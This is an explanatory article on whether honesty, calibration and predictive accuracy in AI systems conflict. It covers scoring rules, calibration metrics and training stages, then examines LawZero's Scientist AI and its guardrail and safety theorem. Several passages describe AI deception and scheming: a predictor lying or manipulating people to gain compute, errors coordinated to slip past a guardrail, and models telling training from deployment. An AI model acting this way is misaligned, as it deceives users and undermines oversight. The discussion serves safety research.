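# Honesty, calibration and predictive accuracy in AI systems: whether they trade off or reinforce one another

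## What accuracy, calibration and honesty mean and how they are measured

An accurate AI system is often right. A calibrated system is right as often as its stated confidence implies, so about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are true. An honest system asserts what it believes. Most of the research concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Researchers disagree about whether improving one of these properties helps the others, harms them or has little effect on them, partly because each of the three terms has more than one meaning.

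### Accuracy

When developers train a language model, accuracy means how well it predicts text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training usually penalizes the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

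Accuracy is the share of test questions a model answers correctly. A model can give different answers to the same question because it draws its words at random from its own probabilities. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) therefore treats accuracy on a single question as the probability that the model answers it correctly, and estimates this from twenty sampled answers.

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, whether or not the event happens, so the accuracy of forecasts means how close the probabilities are to the outcomes over many forecasts. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two websites where the public forecasts world events, each use a formula to measure this.

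Improving one kind of accuracy, such as predicting text, may not improve another, such as answering questions correctly. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) reports that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. People write this often enough that a good predictor of text should predict it, even though it is the wrong answer to a question about mirrors.

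### Calibration, honesty, truthfulness and deception

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single one. A single answer is either right or wrong, so any confidence between 0 and 100% will differ from the outcome. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten answers at 70% confidence, which are perfectly calibrated as a set if seven are right.

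Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue for the practical value of calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops on the answers it gets wrong, so its users can tell which answers to check, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers. This benefit requires more than calibration, because a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would flag no errors. It would lack resolution, the extent to which confidence separates the cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. In a standard example from weather forecasting, a service that announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated, but, as Bröcker (2008) remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition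 of Proper Scores*, few people would call its forecast informative.

Evans and colleagues define three properties of an AI system. A system is honest if it believes every statement it asserts, truthful if every statement it asserts is true, and "undeluded" if every statement it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee that what a system asserts is true. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three definitions.

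Suppose a model's training text ends in March, a country elects a new president in April, and in May the model, when asked who the president is, names the old one. If the model believes this, its answer is honest but wrong. Suppose also that a chatbot selling used cars has good grounds, in its own records, to believe that a car's brakes are faulty, but tells the buyer they are sound. Unknown to the chatbot, a mechanic replaced them that morning, so its statement is true but still dishonest.

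Deception means causing a false belief in someone because doing so serves an end, and it does not require a false statement. A chatbot could truthfully say that a car passed its last inspection and leave out a later crash. Evans and colleagues define a lie by an AI system more narrowly, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards making it true. They leave belief out of this definition because it is unclear what beliefs, if any, one can ascribe to present systems, and because the harm to the listener is the same either way. Where ascribing beliefs does make sense, they expect a good method to yield beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour.

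They also point out that if a rule enforces only honesty, a system that would gain from stating a falsehood can comply by coming to believe it. Training that rewarded both honesty and false statements could therefore make a system's beliefs less accurate.

Machine-learning papers often use "honesty" in a different sense. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) call a model honest if it answers the questions it can answer and declines the rest. Declining, or replying "I don't know", is called abstention, and it is meant to prevent hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. Yang and colleagues compare a model before and after training. The "prudence score" is the share of questions the model declines after training, out of those it answers correctly neither before nor after. The "over-conservativeness score" is the share it declines after training, out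 of those it answered correctly before. Their honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that declined every question would score 0.5, as would one that never declined.

Yang and colleagues explicitly treat what a model knows and what is true as the same thing. They assume that a common model's errors on general knowledge are mostly inventions and rarely false beliefs, and that models rarely give a wrong answer when they have the right one. Under these assumptions, their measurement does not distinguish honesty from truthfulness. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* instead uses "honesty" to mean that a model reports a confidence equal to its chance of answering correctly, which is calibration. A finding that honesty in this sense rises with calibration would be true by definition. Measuring honesty in the strict sense requires an estimate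 of what the model believes that does not rely on the statement being tested.

### Why a good score rewards the real probability

Some ways of scoring forecasts reward misreporting. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, who thinks there is a 70% chance of sun tomorrow. Under a naive score, her honest report earns 0.54 points on average. Falsely claiming to be certain of sun earns 0.7, because she gets the full point 70% of the time.

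In 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in this way, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. He proposed squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences over many forecasts, and lower is better.

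To see why it works, let p be the forecaster's real probability and x the number she reports. She expects a penalty of (1 − x)² with probability p and a penalty of x² otherwise. On average that comes to

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (x − p)², is zero when she reports p and positive otherwise. If her real probability is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

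A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe a proper rule as one that encourages the forecaster to be honest. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also the penalty on next-token predictions. The argument that proper rules encourage honesty assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score and that her forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. It also takes her belief as given, however poor it may be.

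*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error rate, the share of wrong answers, is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right therefore expects the same score whether they report 70% or 99%. A leaderboard that counts right answers gives developers no reason to care which of the two numbers their model reports.

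Even strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.184) than Trinity College Dublin (0.193). But the agency's logarithmic score is infinitely bad because it gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

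### Three forecasters

The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, and since Allan Murphy's work of 1973 statisticians have known how to take it apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To compute the terms, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, likewise averaged over all forecasts. It is subtracted because a larger value improves the score. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency. It depends only on the events, so no forecaster can reduce it. Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score can be split into analogous terms.

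Three hypothetical forecasters predict the same set of events, half of which occur, so the base-rate uncertainty is 0.25. Forecaster A always says 50%. Forecaster B says 90% for half of the events, of which 80% occur, and 10% for the other half, of which 20% occur. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups but says 80% and 20%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | True rates | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
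|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% or 10% | 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

B is more accurate than A but less calibrated, while C is both more accurate and better calibrated than B. Someone could cite the first comparison as evidence that calibration and accuracy conflict, or the second as evidence that they go together. The comparisons differ in whether the information changes. B, unlike A, can tell likely events from unlikely ones, while C has exactly the same information as B but reports it better.

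Bröcker showed that correcting a forecaster's probabilities to match the observed frequencies gives the best expected score possible from the information in those forecasts, so nobody using B's forecasts alone can expect to do better than C. Bröcker also showed that there is no general ranking between two miscalibrated forecasters, because one's poor calibration may hurt the score less than the other's lack of resolution. Correcting B's forecasts to get C's requires a record long enough to show that events B gives a 90% chance happen 80% of the time, and it works only if that continues to be true.

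The penalty for overconfidence also depends on the score. If B went further and claimed 100% and 0%, its Brier score would be 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20, still better than cautious A's, but its logarithmic score would be infinite. C, B and this more extreme version of B are all right 80% of the time if we only count how often the outcome they rated more likely happened.

### Expected calibration error and what it misses

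Researchers who want a figure for calibration alone mostly report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers by confidence into bins, usually 10, 15 or 20 of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

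For yes-or-no forecasts, ECE uses the share of events that happened instead of the share of answers that were right. Forecaster B has an ECE of 0.10, while A and C each have zero.

That tie shows the best-known weakness of ECE. Lane points out that if 60% of cases belong to one class, a classifier that gives that class a probability of 60% in every case has a perfect ECE but is useless. Many papers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equal to a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. For the forecasters above, comparing events that happened with events that did not and counting ties as half, A gets 0.5 and both B and C get 0.8. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so B's exaggeration doesn't affect it.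 *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence that models state before and after reasoning, reports ECE, AUROC and the Brier score because confidence can be calibrated on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Estimates of ECE also depend on how the forecasts are binned. An example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) amounts to forecasting equal numbers of events that never happen and events that always do. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE of zero. If she instead says 49.9% for the impossible events and 50.1% for the certain ones, her forecasts have barely changed and have if anything improved, yet her true ECE jumps to 0.499. Whether a binned estimate shows this jump depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel, but with an even number,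 a boundary at 50% separates them. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) plots this for 1,000 simulated cases and between 1 and 100 bins, and the estimate is roughly zero when the number of bins is odd and roughly one half when it is even. Real models' forecasts rarely cluster so neatly around a boundary, but the number of bins can still affect comparisons between models. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* cites two experimental papers in which changing it changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

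Lane also notes that measured ECE falls as the test set grows, even when the model's quality stays the same, so figures from benchmarks of different sizes are hard to compare. ECE also hides errors about rare events, according to Lane. If a system puts the risk of an accident at 0.1% when it is 1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds only 0.009 to the average.

Public reports on the most capable models often give no calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration score in any. They call this an illustration, not a full survey. OpenAI's earlier technical report on GPT-4 did report calibration.

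### Reading a model's confidence

Every measure of calibration needs a number for the model's confidence, and researchers have three common ways of getting one.

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence in an answer from its token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. For example, four tokens at 90% each give a product of about 66% and a length-adjusted figure of 90%. Anyone with access to the model's internal outputs can calculate this figure for every answer. However, it measures confidence in a particular wording, so it can be low even when the model's confidence in a fact is high, because the probability is split among several ways of stating that fact.

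Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. This works for nearly any task, and users see stated confidence but not token probabilities. However, stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that it conflates whether the model has internal information about its own uncertainty with whether it puts that information accurately into words.

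They can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If fourteen of twenty replies match the model's main answer, its confidence is 70%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* compares the three approaches on open models and finds that agreement between samples tracks correctness best among the methods that need no extra training, although the models remain overconfident by this measure too. The method requires generating twenty answers instead of one. It also can't reliably detect a misconception the model picked up from its training text, since the model may well repeat the error all twenty times.

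Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the signal. The gap between signals may be more useful for studying honesty than either measure alone. If a model's samples agree only 60% of the time but the model writes that it is certain, a researcher has some evidence that its statement differs from its belief. The strength of that evidence depends on whether agreement between samples is a good proxy for belief, which is an open question.

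### Pretraining, RLHF and RLVR

Developers train a language model in stages that reward different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage uses maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel explain is the same as minimising the logarithmic penalty, so it trains the model on a strictly proper score. However, the score measures only how well the model predicts the text. If half of the writers who discuss a question repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 50%, even though it is false.

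Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes afterwards. People judge the model's replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Raters may like a confident tone or agreement with their own opinions. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the model is rewarded most for stating 70% confidence when its own probability is 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, relying on the GPT-4 report, say that RLHF damages calibration even where it improves accuracy.

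Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks have the same flaw. Some researchers have tried to fix the training reward by adding a term for calibration.

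### What the question of a trade-off is about

People who ask whether honesty reduces accuracy may be asking about the best possible system. Such a system would hold the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, its expected score, calculated from those probabilities, would be best if it reported them unchanged. If its prior were sound, its reports would also be calibrated. Any conflict between honesty and accuracy in such a system has to come from something this argument leaves out, such as a forecast that changes the event it describes or a goal other than the score.

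They may instead be asking about the systems that companies build now. The answer then depends on what each stage of training rewards, and we can find it only by experiment. Evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident would not show that an ideal forecaster must choose between honesty and accuracy, and a proof about the ideal forecaster would not show that RLHF is harmless.

Even if accuracy and honesty never conflicted, it would remain an open question whether either makes a system safer. Accurate forecasts help a system pursue any goal, including one its developers would reject. Honesty, as Evans and colleagues define it, restricts what a system asserts but leaves it free to stay silent. A system could forecast the effects of a cyberattack with perfect calibration, assert only what it believed, and carry out the attack without mentioning it.

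## The view that honesty and accuracy support each other

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal, have made the most developed case that honesty and accuracy support each other. They want to build a system whose basic task is to estimate how likely statements are to be true. They argue that the training that makes its estimates accurate also makes them honest, and that a system honest in this way is very unlikely to cause serious harm of its own accord.

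Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed this system, which they call Scientist AI, in February 2025. They worried that the leading companies' focus on agents, AI systems that plan and act by themselves, could lead to misuse or to a permanent loss of human control. According to an overview summarized on LawZero's *Research* page, agency depends on the means to affect the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. Scientist AI would restrict the means and the goals while making the system as intelligent as possible. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but have no preference about what happens. In June 2026 his team published a formal version of the argument, with proofs.

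Bengio thinks today's training methods produce systems that know more than they honestly report. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, including their drive to preserve themselves, and that RLHF teaches it to please them. He agreed when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that current models already represent the truth internally, because this helps them predict text, and then distort it to serve other ends. On this view, a model acquires the beliefs that honesty requires by learning to predict accurately, but it still needs a form of training that doesn't reward it for saying something else.

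### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from the same text as ordinary language models, but LawZero would first rewrite it in a process the team calls contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs that someone has run become factual statements. Everything else becomes a "communication act" of the form "source S said X", with a note of where and when. Such a record can be true even when X is false, as in the team's example that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

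The truth of X then becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer. Whenever a source in the data claims X, training makes the system assign a probability to X itself as part of explaining why the source said it. A component called the Explainer proposes other statements that might help explain the claim, such as statements about the source's motives. The main component, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to all of them.

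This changes what the system learns from a popular myth, such as the saying that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. If people repeat the saying because they have heard it, and would do so just as often whether or not it were true, then by Bayes' rule a thousand repetitions do not change the probability that it is true. A thousand independent reports of something that people rarely report unless it happened would raise the probability sharply. The Predictor has to work out from the rest of its data which case applies.

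The team expects it to do this well because facts make explanations shorter. If a chemical compound has some property, that one fact explains laboratory reports, textbook passages and patents in many languages. An account made up only of who said what would have to explain each of them separately. The team's prior favours shorter descriptions, so it should favour the shared fact. The team supports this assumption with informal arguments and wants others to test it. The assumption looks weakest where most sources share the same error and no measurement contradicts them, because the simplest explanation of their agreement may then be that they are right.

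Most verified facts will come from mathematics and computing, but most of the questions people care about are on other subjects. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts mainly teach the system what a factual statement looks like. A user could then put a question about politics in that form and get the system's own estimate, whereas an ordinary model would give an answer that some person might give. Wiblin replied that he could imagine this generalising well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expected any failure to show up as low confidence.

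### What "honest" means here

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The posterior is the prior P₀ conditioned on Dₙ, the contextualized dataset of n records. Training minimises a penalty that is zero if the Predictor matches this posterior on every query and positive otherwise. The penalty resembles a strictly proper score in this respect.

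LawZero's team calls the posterior honest because it has no reporting policy apart from its probabilities, so nothing adjusts its answers to achieve an outcome. Honesty in this sense means following the evidence without strategy, and the posterior can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are thin. Its probabilities will be calibrated to the extent that the prior fits the world. By the definition in *Truthful AI*, a network that sincerely held a badly mistaken estimate would be honest, but it would fall short of LawZero's standard because its estimate would be far from the posterior.

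The team also defines an accurate Predictor mainly by how close it is to the posterior. Honesty and accuracy therefore support each other by definition in this framework, because the same distance measures both. Three other claims could turn out to be false: that the posterior is close to the truth, that training can get near the posterior, and that a Predictor near it is safe.

An accurate Predictor must also avoid being overconfident relative to the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, it fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%. The team proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. This follows directly from their assumption that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare, since every such failure involves a gap of more than five percentage points. The guarantee covers typical queries,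 so the Predictor could still be overconfident on unusual ones.

### Training that ignores consequences

For a system rewarded for accurate predictions, changing the world might be easier than understanding it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can make his prediction more accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI trained to be right about the future could have similar reasons to lie. It might mislead people into giving it more computing power, or get them to kill one another, since a world without people would be easier to predict.

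LawZero's answer is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of deployed predictions. Developers may train the Predictor on records of the past and to forecast the effects of its own answers. They may not reward it for those effects, or choose between saved versions of the network by how well each one performed after release. If they later observe what its answers led to, they can add this to the dataset for a new training run as ordinary records. Companies might find the rule about saved versions hard to follow, because they would prefer the release that had served their customers best.

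The team also states the condition mathematically. If two sets of possible futures are interchangeable under the prior, training must treat a Predictor and a version of it with those sets' labels swapped in the same way. In the team's example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor that satisfies the condition cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The team acknowledges this gap and says the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

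### The guardrail

Software around the Predictor, which the team calls the scaffold, checks each answer before it reaches the user. It has the Predictor estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and how likely it is if nothing is released. If releasing the answer raises the risk by more than a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold also chooses among them by explicit rules.

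LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the harms its designers listed, so the user gets only the message "noprediction".

The team measures the increase in risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the risk without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. Raising the risk from 0.001% to 0.1% would increase the log-odds by more, 4.61, although it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The scale therefore makes the guardrail sensitive to small probabilities of very bad outcomes. People have to set the threshold because it expresses how much risk they will accept.

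Bengio also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm from each action other companies' agents propose. He told 80,000 Hours that some companies now use a full language model for this, and compared such a monitor to a prison guard who might be corrupt.

### From honesty to safety

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so if the Predictor underestimated the harm from its answers, the guardrail would let harmful answers through. The team's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces such a Predictor, and the argument for it has three steps.

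The argument starts from the premise that serious harm takes many errors, or a few very large ones. An AI that wanted to escape human oversight, for example, would need to get many answers past the guardrail, over a long time and perhaps with many users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge each of them. LawZero's own toxin example is a harder case, since one badly misjudged answer might be enough.

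Next, the team argues that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training loss. The loss measures a Predictor's total disagreement with the posterior. A Predictor can reach a given total in a huge number of ways, most of which spread its errors over unrelated questions. Very few arrange the errors so that together they conceal one harmful plan.

Finally, the training signal depends on how well a network fits the data, not on whether the network would cause harm once deployed. Training could therefore favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does favour.

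To state the result, the designers specify a harm and a limit on how much the system may add to its risk. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than that limit, compared with never answering at all. The team then divides the possible values of the loss into narrow bands and defines two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random initial weights.
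- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share in any band, at any point during training.

The theorem is

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. The probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that it lands in a band times the dangerous share in that band. By the definition of C_bad, each of these shares is at most C_bad times the corresponding share among random networks, which is at most R_shell by the definition of R_shell. Each dangerous share is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Since the probabilities of landing in the various bands add up to 1, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

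If one random network in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplied that share by up to a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the initial share and the multiplier, and the team says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

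C_bad may not be small. Random weights almost never produce a network with low loss, so in the bands that matter most, R_shell describes networks that nobody could find by sampling. Training finds low-loss networks by building internal features that the network uses for many questions at once, and networks built this way may err in much more organised patterns than random ones with the same loss. The team proposes to search for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

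The theorem also defines a dangerous Predictor by its risk under the posterior, Pₙ, so a Predictor that faithfully matched a mistaken posterior could count as safe. The team acknowledges that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior's estimates of harm are correct. The team also has to assume that a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, because many releases that are individually acceptable might add up to a serious risk.

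Readers who reject the premise about C_bad can still accept a weaker result. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. This result does not cover Predictors that are still some distance from the posterior, which include every Predictor anyone will be able to build.

### Ten thousand errors or one

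Bengio introduced the idea of rarity with the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The formal version has a similar example, in which a chatbot severely damages the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each conversation, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

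The result depends almost entirely on the causes of error being independent. Some Predictors might, for example, have an internal feature that makes them treat any message in a warm, caring tone as harmless. They could then misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors had this feature, about 1% would make every error. In the table, each separate cause of error is present in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others.

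| What produces the errors | Separate causes needed | Share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A different cause for each turn | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| One cause for each user | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| One cause for every ten users | 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One feature behind all the errors | 1 | 0.01 |

Bengio's team defines R_shell as the actual share of Predictors with the whole harmful pattern, so the theorem holds even if their errors are correlated. The team presents 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ as an illustration of scale. This answers the logical objection but leaves R_shell without a value, and the example was the main reason to suppose it is astronomically small.

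In an appendix the team offers a more careful argument. It pictures the Predictors with a given loss as points on the surface of a sphere with d dimensions, one for each independent way in which they can differ. Suppose that m of these dimensions matter for the harm. For a point chosen at random, the share of the squared error that falls in those m dimensions averages m/d, and a share far above the average becomes exponentially less likely as d grows. If r is the average share and v the share needed to cause the harm, the probability is at most

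exp(−½ d [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))])

If the average share is 1% and the harm requires 10%, the bound is about 10⁻³¹⁴ with 10,000 dimensions and about 0.0007 with 100. The latter is small, but not negligible for a system that could affect millions of people.

The team expects d to be close to the number of possible queries, which is enormous. But a network computes all its answers from one set of weights, so the answers can't vary freely, and the effective number of dimensions could be far lower. The team concedes that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along the directions in which networks with the same loss differ most. Experiments can measure how far errors spread together in real networks.

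The disadvantage of a shared feature, for a schemer, is that it is conspicuous. A feature that causes thousands of errors raises the loss on every question it affects, and the team requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about safety. Training should therefore remove a crude feature such as blanket trust in a caring tone. It is less likely to remove a feature that is active only in situations that are rare in training, or where the data barely indicate the right answer.

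### Beliefs that the answers do not reveal

In 2021 Paul Christiano and two colleagues described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A capable system may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Developers cannot simply train it to report that information, because they have no independent record of it to check the answers against. If they reward answers that look right to people, the system may learn to give the answers people would give.

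Contextualization partly addresses this problem. The latent variables are sentences in ordinary language, so people can read them and ask about them in the factual form. The Explainer's statements must also help predict the data, which makes it harder for the system to give a plausible-sounding explanation that did not affect its answer.

To describe what this achieves, Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computation, its confident answers are correct. But it may answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out, so it can withhold knowledge without lying. Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, for which neither "true" nor "false" would be justified, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. The question of whether the posterior probability of an accident lies between 0.90 and 0.95 has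 a definite answer, even though nobody knows if the accident will happen.

The team admits that its solution is incomplete because some beliefs may be impossible to express in words. A process hidden in the network's weights could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers about safety. The team replies that this would take a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare and which training doesn't select for. So the part of ELK that contextualization leaves unsolved again depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad.

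A latent variable could also come to mean something other than its words. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule this out. For instance, the probability of "this will harm people" might become the probability that people would call it harmful. The two would agree in most of the training data but differ when the harm was hard to see. The team suggests checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and whether the system distinguishes properly between "X" and "someone said X".

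One of LawZero's experiments shows that ordinary language models can detect some changes to their own processing without being deliberately trained to. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of disturbance in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell training from deployment. The models were not Scientist AI, and the experiment did not test whether they would behave differently in the two settings. But if a Predictor behaved differently once deployed, one could not tell from its training loss how far its deployed answers were from the posterior.

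### Objections from outside

Some critics doubt that a system can understand the world without acting in it. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often, but data on lighters and cancer alone cannot establish whether lighters cause cancer, while an experiment could. Defenders reply that causes come before their effects, that people are usually right when they describe causes, and that existing data include the results of many experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what followed, and could estimate which new experiment would be most informative. The larger system that carried out the experiment would be an agent, and the published theorem does not cover agents built around the Predictor. If competitive research needs such agents, the objection still applies to the claim that LawZero has shown capable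 AI can be safe.

An honest answer may be dangerous. A critic points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the most accurate reply might be a list of steps that includes building a powerful agent. LawZero would rely on the guardrail to withhold such a reply, which works only if the Predictor detects the danger and the operator leaves the guardrail in place. Bengio says his guarantee doesn't cover people who use the system to do harm.

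A questioner at Bengio's talk worried that attackers who knew how LawZero sorts its data could plant falsehoods in it. Bengio replied that text from the web would enter the data only as a claim by its source. The system would then weigh the possibility that the claim is true against every other explanation of why someone wrote it. This gives no protection if the attacker corrupts the sorting software or a source that LawZero treats as verified.

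The theory is also more developed than the engineering. The team defines what contextualized data should look like but gives no finished algorithm for producing it. Its claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The safety guarantee requires training a model from scratch, which at the scale of the leading systems would cost far more than LawZero has. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his group would first fine-tune existing models, giving up the guarantee, and would train models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch to compare with ordinary models of the same size. He hopes to show that the approach reduces deception without reducing capability.

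The second half of that comparison is difficult. LawZero has found that most of the openly available models it tried lose performance on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. A drop in a fine-tuned model's score might therefore be poor evidence that honesty reduces capability. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models, because a model that represents causes should perform better when circumstances change. Good results on deception would support the claim that honesty and capability can improve together, but they would not measure C_bad.

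### What withheld answers cost

Even if honesty, accuracy and safety never conflict inside the Predictor, the guardrail reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. In the toxin example, the user never sees the estimate of 55%, even though it may be both accurate and honest.

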